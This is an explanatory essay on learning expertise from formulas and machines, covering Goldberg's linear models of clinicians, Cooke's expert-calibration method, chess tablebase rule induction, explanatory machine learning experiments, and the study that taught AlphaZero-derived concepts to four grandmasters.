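A formula copied from someone's judgements can be more accurate than the person because people are inconsistent. Suppose an admissions officer rates students using two test scores, A and B. The scores are unrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance measures how spread out numbers are, and its square root is the standard deviation). A student's later success is A + B + luck, where luck has a variance of 2. The officer counts A twice as heavily as B and is also affected by mood and tiredness, so the rating is 2A + B + mood, where mood has a variance of 4. The officer's accuracy is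 the correlation between rating and success:

correlation = covariance / (standard deviation of rating × standard deviation of success)

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. Ratings and success share only A and B, so their covariance is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. The standard deviation of the ratings is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and that of success is √(1 + 1 + 2) = 2. The correlation is therefore 3 / (3 × 2) = 0.5.

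If somebody fits a formula to many of the officer's ratings, the moods average out and the result is close to 2A + B. Its covariance with success is still 3, but its standard deviation is only √5, or about 2.24, so its correlation with success is 3 / (2.24 × 2) = 0.67. The formula is more accurate than the officer even though it has the officer's mistaken weights. Correcting the weights to A + B would raise the correlation only to 0.71.

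In this example everything the formula leaves out is noise. A real expert might also notice something important that a simple sum can't express, and the formula would lose it. Goldberg used an equation that includes both effects:

expert's accuracy = M × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

formula's accuracy = M × E

- M is how closely the expert's formula matches the best possible linear formula.
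- E is how well that best formula predicts the truth.
- S is how well the expert's own formula predicts the expert's judgements.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas miss, so it is positive if the expert has some real insight that a linear formula can't capture.

For the average psychologist, M was 0.68, E was 0.46, S was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Multiplying by S lowers the psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07 compared with the formula's, and the term with C raises it by a little under 0.05. So the psychologists had some insight that the formulas lacked, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy more than this insight raised it.

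Experts on the MMPI believed that they had to read the scales as a pattern, in which the meaning of one score depends on the others, and Goldberg says that the psychologists in the study believed this too. But a formula that Goldberg had derived from known diagnoses, which only adds three of the scales and subtracts two others, had a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist. So the experts were wrong about what the task required, at least for telling these two groups of patients apart. They may also have misdescribed their own thinking, as language models do when they explain their arithmetic. We can't tell from Goldberg's results, because a formula can reproduce somebody's judgements without following the same steps.

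Later research mostly agrees with Goldberg about accuracy. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks (249 in the version published in 2008) and almost 320,000 judgements. The average correlation with the truth was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for formulas fitted to their judgements. This comparison somewhat favours the formulas, because Karelaia and Hogarth didn't test the formulas on new cases. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) also found that such formulas did better than people, especially when there was an objective way to check the answer.

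A short formula can contain the useful part of an expert's judgement, even when the expert can't describe it. People could learn Goldberg's formulas from a sheet of paper. But someone first has to know which facts to put into a formula, and the expertise is often in knowing this. In tasks with more than three relevant facts, Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges who had to find or assess the facts themselves reached an average correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for judges who received them as ready-made numbers. The formulas' advantage was also smaller when the judges had to find the facts or had more expertise.

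The meta-analysis also has some evidence that people learn this kind of judgement better when experimenters tell them how the facts relate to the outcome. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that it helped to give people the right answer after each case, or to show them how they had been weighting the facts. This favours explaining the relationship over practice, at least for laboratory tasks that a simple formula fits well. The chick sexers did learn from practice, but it involved millions of birds.

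Copying a neural network in this way is less promising. A formula improves on a psychologist by removing random variation, but a network that classifies images or predicts costs always gives the same answer to the same input. Whatever the formula misses is therefore more likely to be skill, as it seems to have been with Eshbaugh's linear copy of a network.

### How well experts know what they know

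Experts often have to say how sure they are, for example when a government asks how likely a volcano is to erupt. Their answer is also a claim about their own judgement, and it can be false. In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for checking such claims, which is usually called the Classical Model.

In a typical study, each expert gives three numbers for every unknown quantity. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. Some of the questions are *calibration questions*, which are from the same field and have answers that the researchers know or will soon learn, but the experts don't know. If an expert's probabilities are right, about 5% of these answers should fall below the lowest number, 45% in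 each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest.

*Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* explains how Cooke scores the experts. For N questions, the analyst calculates

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of answers that should fall in interval i, and sᵢ is the share that did. The expert's *statistical accuracy* is the probability of getting a D at least this large by chance if the expert's probabilities were right. Suppose that out of ten answers, three fall below an expert's lowest number, two in each middle interval, and three above the highest. The expert was 90% sure of ranges that contained the answer only four times in ten. D is about 15, and the statistical accuracy is about 0.002. Another expert, with none, five, four and one in the same intervals, would score about 0.68.

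An expert could do well on this measure by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how narrow the ranges are. When combining the experts' answers, the analyst weights each expert by the product of the two scores. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight.

Most experts know their fields but misjudge how far to trust their own estimates. In 49 studies since 2006, on subjects such as volcanoes, melting ice sheets and food poisoning, only 140 of 530 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. The other 390 gave probabilities that a statistician would normally reject as inconsistent with the answers.

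Some experts were consistently better than others, though. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) tested this by randomly shuffling the answers to each question among a study's experts, 1,000 times per study. If the differences between experts had been luck, the shuffled panels would have looked much like the real ones. But in 42 of the 49 studies, the experts' average statistical accuracy was higher in the real panel than in the typical shuffled one.

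Weighting the experts by their scores also produced better combined judgments than weighting them equally. The researchers calculated the weights from 80% of the calibration questions and tested the results on the rest. The weighted combination had the higher overall score in 42 of the 49 studies. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, but its statistical accuracy was slightly lower on average, at 0.43 against 0.54 for the equal combination.

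Asking experts for ranges helped even without the scores. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' middle estimates averaged 533, but combining their full probability distributions gave a middle estimate quite close to 200. Across 570 such questions, averaging the middle estimates led to errors 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with Cooke's weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting experts say how unsure they were. Weighting the experts reduced the remaining error by a little over a tenth.

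*The Classical Model*, a book chapter on the method's background, acknowledges that some researchers on expert judgement don't consider it appropriate. The method also gives a decision maker better estimates without revealing how the best experts arrived at theirs, so the decision maker uses their expertise without learning it. And it depends on questions with known answers, which take time and detailed knowledge of the subject to find. Chess endgames with only a few pieces are an exception, because a computer can work out the right answer for every position.

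## Chess endgame databases: perfect play without explanation

A tablebase is a database that gives the result of perfect play and the best moves for every position of a chess endgame, the stage when only a few pieces are left. Learners can look up the right answer for any position, so they don't have to wonder whether an explanation is faithful to the machine. But they still have to turn millions of answers into something they can use during a game, and people have been working on that since around 1980.

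### Working backwards from checkmate

A program builds a tablebase from the end of the game:

1. It lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. If the player to move is already checkmated, it marks the position as lost.
2. It looks for positions where the player to move has at least one move that leaves the opponent in a lost position. It marks these as won.
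3. It looks for positions where every legal move leaves the opponent in a won position. It marks these as lost.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds nothing new to mark. Whatever remains is a draw.

The round in which the program marks a position shows how many moves the win takes. Step 3 is the slowest because a single escape saves the defender, so the program has to check every move. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, describes the usual shortcut, which is to store the number of legal moves in each position and subtract one each time a move turns out to lose. The position is lost when the count reaches zero. For king and pawn against king, this process shows that the longest win takes 19 moves.

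The program that builds a tablebase needs the rules of chess but no advice about how to play, and it produces no such advice. If one idea wins ten thousand positions, the tablebase has ten thousand separate entries with nothing to connect them. A player can look up the best move in each position but not the reason for it.

### Roycroft and the two bishops

In 1983, a tablebase by Ken Thompson of Bell Labs proved that two bishops almost always beat a knight, though the win can take 66 moves. Chess books had wrongly taught that the knight could draw if the defender reached a setup that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published in 1851.

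Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, wanted to know whether a computer could teach a subject too complicated for even the best experts to work out by themselves. This endgame was a good candidate. The books had the result wrong, so they couldn't have taught anyone how to win it. Thompson supplied the database, and John Roycroft, the editor of the endgame magazine *EG*, studied the ending with its help. Michie's group then tested him. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, call Roycroft the world's foremost endgame scholar and report that he couldn't master the whole ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery".

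So an expert with a perfect source and plenty of motivation closed only part of the gap. He was one person, though, and a less experienced player might have learned much less. Michie's group were struck by how much he had managed, and decided to move on to queen against two bishops, an ending they expected to be even harder.

Roycroft could put some of what he learned into words. He divided a sample win into five phases, and *EG* began to publish detailed descriptions of how to win the ending. He credited this to long interaction with the database. But with a list of phases, a player knows only roughly what should happen next, and not which of a dozen similar bishop moves will bring it about. The tests suggest that what Roycroft had worked out didn't cover every position.

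The group had less success with the queen ending. They sent thirteen grandmasters a perfectly played win lasting 71 moves and asked them to describe its main features, such as phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked the group not to make their comments public. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the grandmasters were awed by the complexity of the problem. Some of those who didn't reply may just have been busy, but the three who replied can't have been very confident in their answers.

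### Michie's human window

Michie thought people can use knowledge only if it falls within what he called the human window. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) explains that he meant the class of programs that strike the right balance between how much they store and how much they calculate.

A tablebase needs almost no calculation, but it is too large for a person to memorize. Thompson's file for the two-bishop ending has about 121 million entries, while a grandmaster knows some 50,000 chess patterns, by one estimate that Shapiro cites. A program that contains only the rules of chess and works out everything else by trying moves could be printed on a few pages, but a person would need years to carry out its calculations for one difficult position. Useful advice for people must have few enough rules to remember and few enough steps to do in one's head.

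Readability also matters to people who only supervise a machine. Shapiro recounts how productivity at the Hoogovens steel mill fell in 1975 after the company installed a highly automated control system. The operators didn't fully understand the system, so they stepped in late, only once something was clearly going wrong.

### Shapiro's readable rules

Alen Shapiro, a doctoral student at Edinburgh, wanted to produce rules for an endgame that were completely correct and that a person could understand and check by applying them mentally. He chose an ending in which White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. White moves first, and the rules have to determine whether White can win. White wins 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions, or 62%. None of the chess books Shapiro consulted covered this ending.

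His main tool was ID3, a program by the computer scientist Ross Quinlan that turns examples into a decision tree. Each question in the tree leads either to another question or to a verdict. A person supplies a list of features that might matter, such as whether White's king is in check, and ID3 chooses which ones to use and in what order. Given 36 features and the database's verdicts, it produced trees that classified every position correctly. The trees averaged about 96 nodes (questions and verdicts), and Shapiro considered them much too hard for people to understand.

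In *structured induction*, which Shapiro developed with Tim Niblett, an expert splits the problem into smaller questions, then splits those again until a programmer can code each one easily. ID3 then builds a separate small tree for each question from examples the expert provides. Shapiro allowed no more than seven features in a tree.

The experts started from the observation that White is one move from promoting the pawn, so Black can avoid losing only by causing a delay. The top-level tree asks five questions in order:

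1. Can White safely capture the rook? If so, White wins.
2. Is there a simple delay to promoting the pawn? If so, White doesn't win.
3. Does Black control the square where the pawn would promote? If so, White doesn't win.
4. Is White in stalemate? If so, White doesn't win.
5. Does Black have a good threat of a delayed skewer, a check that forces the king aside and exposes the new queen behind it? If so, White doesn't win.

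If the answer to all five is no, White wins. The second and fifth questions have trees of their own, and so do some of the questions in those trees. The complete solution has nine trees and 108 nodes, which makes it slightly longer than the trees people couldn't read. It was readable because it was organised so that each tree dealt with one idea that already meant something to a chess player.

Questions 4 and 5 together decide only 149 positions, so a student who never learned them would still classify more than 99.9% of positions correctly. Shapiro noticed something similar in king and pawn against king, and suggested leaving a few rare exceptions out of a rule to keep it within the human window.

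### Who supplied the concepts

After four weeks of work, Shapiro's rules misclassified 1,918 positions, slightly under 1%. Another six weeks with Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, reduced the errors to 15. The complete database for this ending became available only after that, and Shapiro used it to find and fix the remaining errors in under two hours. The rules also exposed a mistake in the database. Its builders had assumed that White could always avoid stalemate by promoting the pawn to a rook instead of a queen, but this doesn't work in one position.

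These rules came from people's examples rather than from a database, which served mainly to check them. Shapiro did take the answers from a database for king and pawn against king, and the resulting trees were less understandable. When a rule disagreed with the database, he could adjust the definition of a feature until the error went away, whereas an expert would have insisted on features that made sense.

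Shapiro also estimated how much the expert's way of splitting the problem was worth. He measured a person's initial uncertainty about whether a position is a win, in bits:

uncertainty = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

White wins 62% of the positions, so the uncertainty about whether White wins is 0.959 bits, and a perfect rule removes all of it. With the problem split up, ID3 needed only 61 examples to build a perfect solution. Shapiro then gave it the same 61 examples without the split. The resulting trees classified only 72% of positions correctly on average, compared with 62% for always answering "White wins". They removed 0.151 bits of uncertainty, so he credited the other 0.808 bits, or 84% of the total, to the structure that the experts had supplied.

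The exact figure depends on ID3, as Shapiro acknowledged, and a better learning program might have needed less help. Still, the experts made the solution readable and contributed most of what made it work, and a trained network comes with no such experts.

Shapiro turned the rules into a tutorial manual and thought it could help people learn, but his evidence is mostly his own progress. He knew nothing about this ending when he began, and by the later stages he could discuss its complexities with Kopec as an equal. That is encouraging, but he had spent weeks building the rules, which is very different from reading them.

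### Letting the machine propose concepts

For endings that no expert understands, Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted the machine to invent the concepts as well. Their colleague Stephen Muggleton wrote CIGOL, a program that attempted this. They tried it on the simple problem of recognising illegal positions with two kings and a white rook. The program started with only the squares on which the pieces stood, and no features.

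In one session, a user entered two illegal positions, one with the white king on c4 and the black king on d5, and the other with them on c5 and d6. CIGOL first proposed that any position with the kings on those two files (columns) and the rook on h1 is illegal, which the user rejected. It then proposed a new relation, labelled "p39", that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. It prompted the user for a better name, and the user typed "adjacent".

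CIGOL had found a useful concept in the raw data, but the user recognised it immediately because people already have a word for it. If the concept had been new to chess, the user would have had to work out what "p39" meant before deciding whether to accept it. Michie and Hayes-Michie believed that their work had opened a new area of computer science, but CIGOL's result fell far short of explaining a 71-move win.

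Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko returned to the problem in 2009 with the ending of king, bishop and knight against a lone king, which even strong players can find difficult. They wanted to turn the tablebase into material for teaching the ending. They combined a limited search with a method in which an expert explains particular examples and the program has to use those reasons in its rules. The tablebase gave the program access to perfect play, but a person still supplied much of the vocabulary.

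### Ultra-strong machine learning

In 1988 Michie proposed a stricter test of whether a machine's knowledge is usable. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes its three grades. A *weak* learner gets better at its task from data. A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An *ultra-strong* learner communicates it in a form that measurably improves a person's performance beyond what the person could achieve by studying the data alone. Readable rules are therefore not enough to meet the highest grade, as the attempt to teach with MYCIN's rules had already suggested.

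The test needs two similar groups of people. One studies the examples alone, and the other also sees the machine's explanation. Both then answer new questions:

explanatory effect = average score with the explanation − average score without it

Unlike the share of the gap closed, this measure doesn't compare people with the machine.

Muggleton and colleagues published the first successful demonstration in 2018. They used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules instead of a network of weights. The task was to learn a relational concept, one defined by how things are connected, as "grandparent" is. People couldn't reliably work out the concept from the examples alone, but they could apply the machine's definition to new cases. So some ideas are hard to discover but fairly easy to use once stated, and a machine's explanation should be most valuable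 for these.

### When explanations make people worse

The next experiments showed that an accurate explanation can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people the Island Game, which is noughts and crosses in disguise. Players take turns claiming territories on three islands, and win by holding all three territories on one island or three with the same resource. The disguise kept people from simply using what they already knew.

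Participants first chose moves in 15 positions, of which they could win five in one move, five in two and five in three. They then practised on nine more and saw the right answer each time. One group also saw explanations in words and pictures, generated from the rules of a program called MIPlain. Finally, everyone took a test on rotated and flipped versions of the first 15 positions.

MIPlain's rules relied on the idea of a *pair*, two marks in a line whose third square is empty. Its rule for winning in two moves was to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. The opponent can't win immediately and can block only one of your pairs. Without the idea of a pair, a player would have to check that every possible reply still allows a win. The rule for winning in three moves was to make one pair so that, after the opponent is forced to block it, the two-move rule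 applies.

Ai and colleagues proposed two conditions, which they call a cognitive window, for an explanation to help. The first concerns learning the rules. They assume that a learner searches through all the sets of rules that an explanation might mean, and the number of these is

mⁿ × p^((1 + j) × n)

where n is the number of rules, m is the number of forms a rule can take, p is the number of concepts available, and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. With four forms, two conditions and, say, ten concepts, there are 4,000 possibilities for a single rule and 16 million for two. MIPlain used five rules to express the three-move strategy, which would give about 10¹⁸. If the number is above what a particular group of people can handle, the explanation should make them worse.

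Under the other condition, an explanation should help only if using its rules requires a person to keep sufficiently less in mind than solving the problem with only the basic rules of the game. Ai and colleagues measure this by adding up all the symbols a person has to remember while applying a rule. Making one legal move in noughts and crosses, for example, takes 34 units, mostly for remembering the board before and after. For wins in one move, the total is the same with the explanation as with the basic rules, because a player just has to look for the winning square.

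The results fitted this account. Compared with people who taught themselves, those given explanations that met both conditions did significantly better, and those given explanations that failed the conditions did significantly worse. The explanations were correct and the game was no harder than noughts and crosses, so the problem was how much the explanations demanded of the learner. The account is less useful for planning a lesson, because the limit on learning varies between groups and nobody can calculate it in advance.

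### Explanations written by language models

In these experiments, people wrote the templates that turned the rules into sentences, which takes an expert's time for every new subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried using language models instead in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. The skill they studied was finding a fault with as few tests as possible. Participants saw an electrical circuit with one broken part and chose where to test first.

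A good test rules out about half of the possible faults, whatever the result. If there are eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven provides only 0.54 bits on average. The researchers scored each choice by how much information it provided, giving the best available test a score of 1.

A logic program learned the strategy, and several language models translated it into plain English. The researchers checked the highest-rated explanations for errors before using them. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from examples with feedback, 62 also received the models' explanations, and 42 received short ones written by an expert. They then answered 15 questions, five each about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The pipe and list questions tested whether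 they could apply the strategy elsewhere.

Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference overall in any of the three subjects. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, the expert's explanations raised scores on circuits by about one standard deviation compared with no explanation, while the models' explanations made no difference. This is weak evidence, since the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance and it split a small sample into smaller groups.

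The result for the language models is still informative because, in this trial, models' ratings of clarity didn't predict what people learned. Three models acting as judges had rated explanations from the same system above the handwritten templates that had worked in earlier experiments, favouring the extra context and detail. Ai and colleagues suspect that this detail was the problem, since the expert's versions were brief and kept to the main decision rule. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well explain better.

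## AlphaZero's chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Tablebases give perfect answers only for positions with a few pieces. For the rest of chess, the best advice comes from programs that play far better than any person. One of these, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internals and taught them to four grandmasters. No other experiment has come as close to testing whether people can learn something new from the inside of a network.

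AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search then tries out continuations, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and chooses a move. During training, the network learns to predict which move the search will choose and who will win.

### Concepts people already knew

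In an earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested only for concepts that people could already define. They took some definitions from Stockfish, another chess program, and wrote 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They calculated each concept's value in up to 100,000 positions from human games, ran AlphaZero's network on the same positions, and recorded its activations. Then they fitted a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of one layer's activations that predicts the concept's value, and tested it on new positions.

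Many of the probes were accurate, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Accuracy often stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. McGrath and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicted the network's evaluation from the number of each kind of piece. The weights were close to the values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns.

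A probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. It also can't find a concept nobody has thought of. The probes typically stopped improving around the tenth of the network's 20 blocks, so the later blocks were either choosing moves or computing something the probes didn't test for. McGrath and colleagues also searched automatically for recurring patterns in the activations, but they couldn't explain most of the ones they found in the later layers. They ended by asking whether people could "learn something new" from AlphaZero, and five of them later worked on the grandmaster study.

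### From lines of play to a concept vector

To find concepts without naming them first, Schut and colleagues began with positions in which the networks of two versions of AlphaZero ranked different moves first. One version was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, so their differences came from what AlphaZero had learned late in training.

For each position they took the line (sequence of moves) that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with inferior lines from the same search. They assumed that the preferred line was better because it contained more of some concept. If so, there should be a concept vector v, a direction in the activations that stands for the concept, that meets this condition at every step t:

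v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for an inferior line. The vector v has one weight for each activation, and the dot means multiplying each weight by its activation and adding up the products. Of the vectors that meet the conditions, the program picks the one whose weights have the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs. This tends to set most of the weights to zero. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece.

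Suppose a layer had only three activations, with these values:

| Step | Preferred line | Inferior line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 6, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 5, 3 | 2, 2, 3 |

The vector (0, 1, 0) picks out the second activation, which is higher in the preferred line both times, at 6 against 2 and 5 against 2. The other two activations don't separate the lines at both steps. (A vector of zeros would also meet the conditions as written, so a working program has to require a minimum difference.)

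The real vectors were much longer. Schut and colleagues focused on two late layers, one of which has 16,384 activations. They chose these because positions from AlphaZero's games produced a wider variety of activation patterns there than positions from grandmaster games. They made the conditions stricter by adding inferior lines that branch off only after one or more good moves. But a few lines of play still can't determine 16,384 weights, and many of the vectors would have fitted one position by chance.

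### Teaching a weaker network first

To remove concepts that had been found by accident, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could help another player. The first students were earlier versions of AlphaZero's network. For each concept, the researchers looked for positions in which the concept's vector separated the preferred line from an inferior one. They then chose the latest version of the network that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained this student to copy AlphaZero's choices in some of the positions and tested it on the others.

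This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the 20% rule for choosing the student. In their examples of the surviving concepts, 50 passes through a small set of positions helped the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of ordinary training. Other students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less.

The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each concept vector from the activation patterns in AlphaZero's games and from those in human games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

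"New" here means only that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, so someone may already have had the idea. A manoeuvre that strong players understand but rarely get to use might pass this test. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a "new" concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage, and be new only in where it applies.

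### A queen for a bishop and a knight

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings a piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3.

The reason appears four moves later, when White lets Black take the queen in return for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, White gives up nine points for six. Players normally sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but here White carries on developing pieces. Black's pawn on h6 leaves the black king vulnerable, and White is better, but White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

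Another puzzle for the same concept starts with a quiet queen move. In one continuation, White later advances and gives up the pawn in front of its king, which players normally avoid because it exposes the king. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and called the pawn advance "not natural" after seeing the solution.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term purposes, often to improve the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They also graphed how the concept relates to named concepts and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces, but those links wouldn't help anybody find the bishop move. Still, the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

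### The grandmasters' scores

All four participants had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two studied the same ones. They first chose moves in four puzzles per concept and wrote down their reasoning. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, including the lines from its search. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues had divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random and never told the players which puzzles belonged together.

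An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so AlphaZero's own score is 100% and the share of the gap closed is easy to calculate.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 38% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 22% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 15% |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 29% |

Together the players went from 25% to 47%, a gain of 22 points out of a possible 75. (The paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6%, which fits 7 out of 16 better than 7 out of 15. With 16 puzzles, the players' pooled gain would be 28% of what was possible.) The player who started lowest gained the most, and the highest starter gained the least. Differences in how much the players had to learn would produce this pattern, but so would bad luck in some of the first scores.

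Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which they call statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If players gained 11 puzzles in total, and results rose for eight concepts and fell for two, the ordinary standard error across concepts can't be much below 0.3. The gain might still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. Treating every puzzle as independent gives a similar result, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of roughly 4 to 40 percentage points.

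### Other explanations for the gain

With four people and four puzzles per concept in each phase, a few easier puzzles in the last phase could account for much of the improvement. Dividing the puzzles at random prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but chance differences can still matter in such a small sample. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say a larger study would be needed to draw statistical conclusions.

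The lack of a control group is a bigger problem, because more puzzles wouldn't solve it. The players may have learned only that these puzzles had strange answers. After seeing twelve solutions full of quiet retreats and odd sacrifices, a player will look harder for such moves in the next twelve, whether or not they have understood a particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas and so are less easily primed than weaker players. That is reasonable, but one of these players failed all of the first twelve puzzles and solved five of the next twelve, so a change of attitude could still have helped a lot.

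Schut and colleagues compared student networks trained on a concept with student networks trained on random AlphaZero positions. If they had also given some grandmasters random positions with AlphaZero's lines, they could have separated learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Such controls are practical with ordinary players. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes an experiment on forks and pins, two basic chess tactics, in which every learner saw recommended moves, but some got useful explanations, some got placebo explanations, and some got none.

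A post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, discusses the study's first version, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and suggests another explanation. It points out that people often know an idea and see it in a position but reject it because they miss a later move. A player could easily think of provoking the pawn to h6 and still overlook the queen sacrifice that justifies it. On this view, the grandmasters lacked AlphaZero's ability to calculate, which no lesson can give them.

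This explains the low first scores better than it explains the gain, since nobody gets much better at calculating during a short study. But the lesson may have encouraged players to keep calculating lines they would usually have dismissed early. That would be a useful habit to learn from a machine, though it isn't the concept the vector represents.

According to the post, the participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had coauthored the 2022 study and analysed AlphaZero's games for it, so at least one participant already knew AlphaZero's style unusually well.

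Another difficulty is that the marking measured agreement with AlphaZero, which isn't quite the same as playing well. The concepts came from positions where AlphaZero disagreed with a version of itself only 75 Elo points weaker. By the Elo formula, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one, so some of the moves marked wrong may have been nearly as good. Schut and colleagues also note that AlphaZero trains to play optimally, whereas people choose moves that exploit an opponent's limited time, energy or strength. A grandmaster could therefore have a good practical reason to reject AlphaZero's move. Nobody tested whether the lessons helped the players win more games.

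### Learning without words

The players learned the concepts from chosen examples and AlphaZero's lines showing what would happen next, without written descriptions. The method doesn't produce descriptions, and Schut and colleagues avoided writing their own for the lessons because a bad one might have spoiled the test. They think a truly new concept may need a new word, since existing words are tied to existing ideas.

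Strong chess players are used to learning from puzzles, because coaches often teach a theme by setting a series of them. The method might work less well for people with less experience or in subjects without such a tradition. Even when a grandmaster solves the next puzzle correctly, that doesn't show that the player has the same concept that the vector represents.

The players also never saw the vectors. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's internals to choose which positions to show them, and the players learned from those positions and their solutions. John Roycroft had learned from a database of perfect endgame play in much the same way, but he had to organise the material himself. The vectors may have made the lessons more efficient by grouping positions that share an idea. This grouping is the part of the study that matters most for microscope AI, but its effect can't be measured without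 a control group, especially since Go players have learned a good deal from engine moves alone.

To produce the puzzles, the researchers had to run AlphaZero's network and search to get the lines, find positions that fitted each vector, and supply the answers. Reading the weights would not have been enough. They did this without deploying AlphaZero, but it is not the kind of model Hubinger had in mind for microscope AI. It is trained to win games and searches for the best move, so it would fail his check for optimisation. That hardly matters for a chess program, but a similar study of a more general model would start from the kind of system that microscope AI is supposed to avoid.

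Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. A player who preferred the natural bishop move could then find out what was wrong with it. This would probably teach more than a fixed set of lines.

### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with grandmasters. AlphaZero's code is proprietary, and Schut and colleagues can't release the players' individual answers for privacy reasons. But they published all the positions used in the human test, so other researchers could give them to new players and add a control group.

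In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) later applied similar vectors to a different network, which has 270 million weights and plays at grandmaster level without search. They looked for six familiar concepts, such as control of the centre. In early layers, the vectors could be used to detect the best-detected concepts with about 80 to 85% accuracy, but by the fifteenth of 18 layers accuracy was typically between 50 and 65%.

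Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's processing becomes increasingly alien in the layers closer to its choice of move. This resembles the falling part of Olah's curve, in which stronger models use concepts that people find harder to recognise, but the study compares layers of a single model, not models of different strengths. The last layers of any chess network have to turn an assessment of the position into a move, so they may seem alien only because they discard information that is no longer needed.

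Vectors fitted to ordinary positions lost between 4 and 11 percentage points of accuracy when tested on Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places and so makes memorised openings useless. A vector that seems to stand for a general idea may therefore depend partly on familiar arrangements of pieces, which is a reason to test AlphaZero's concepts on unusual positions as well.

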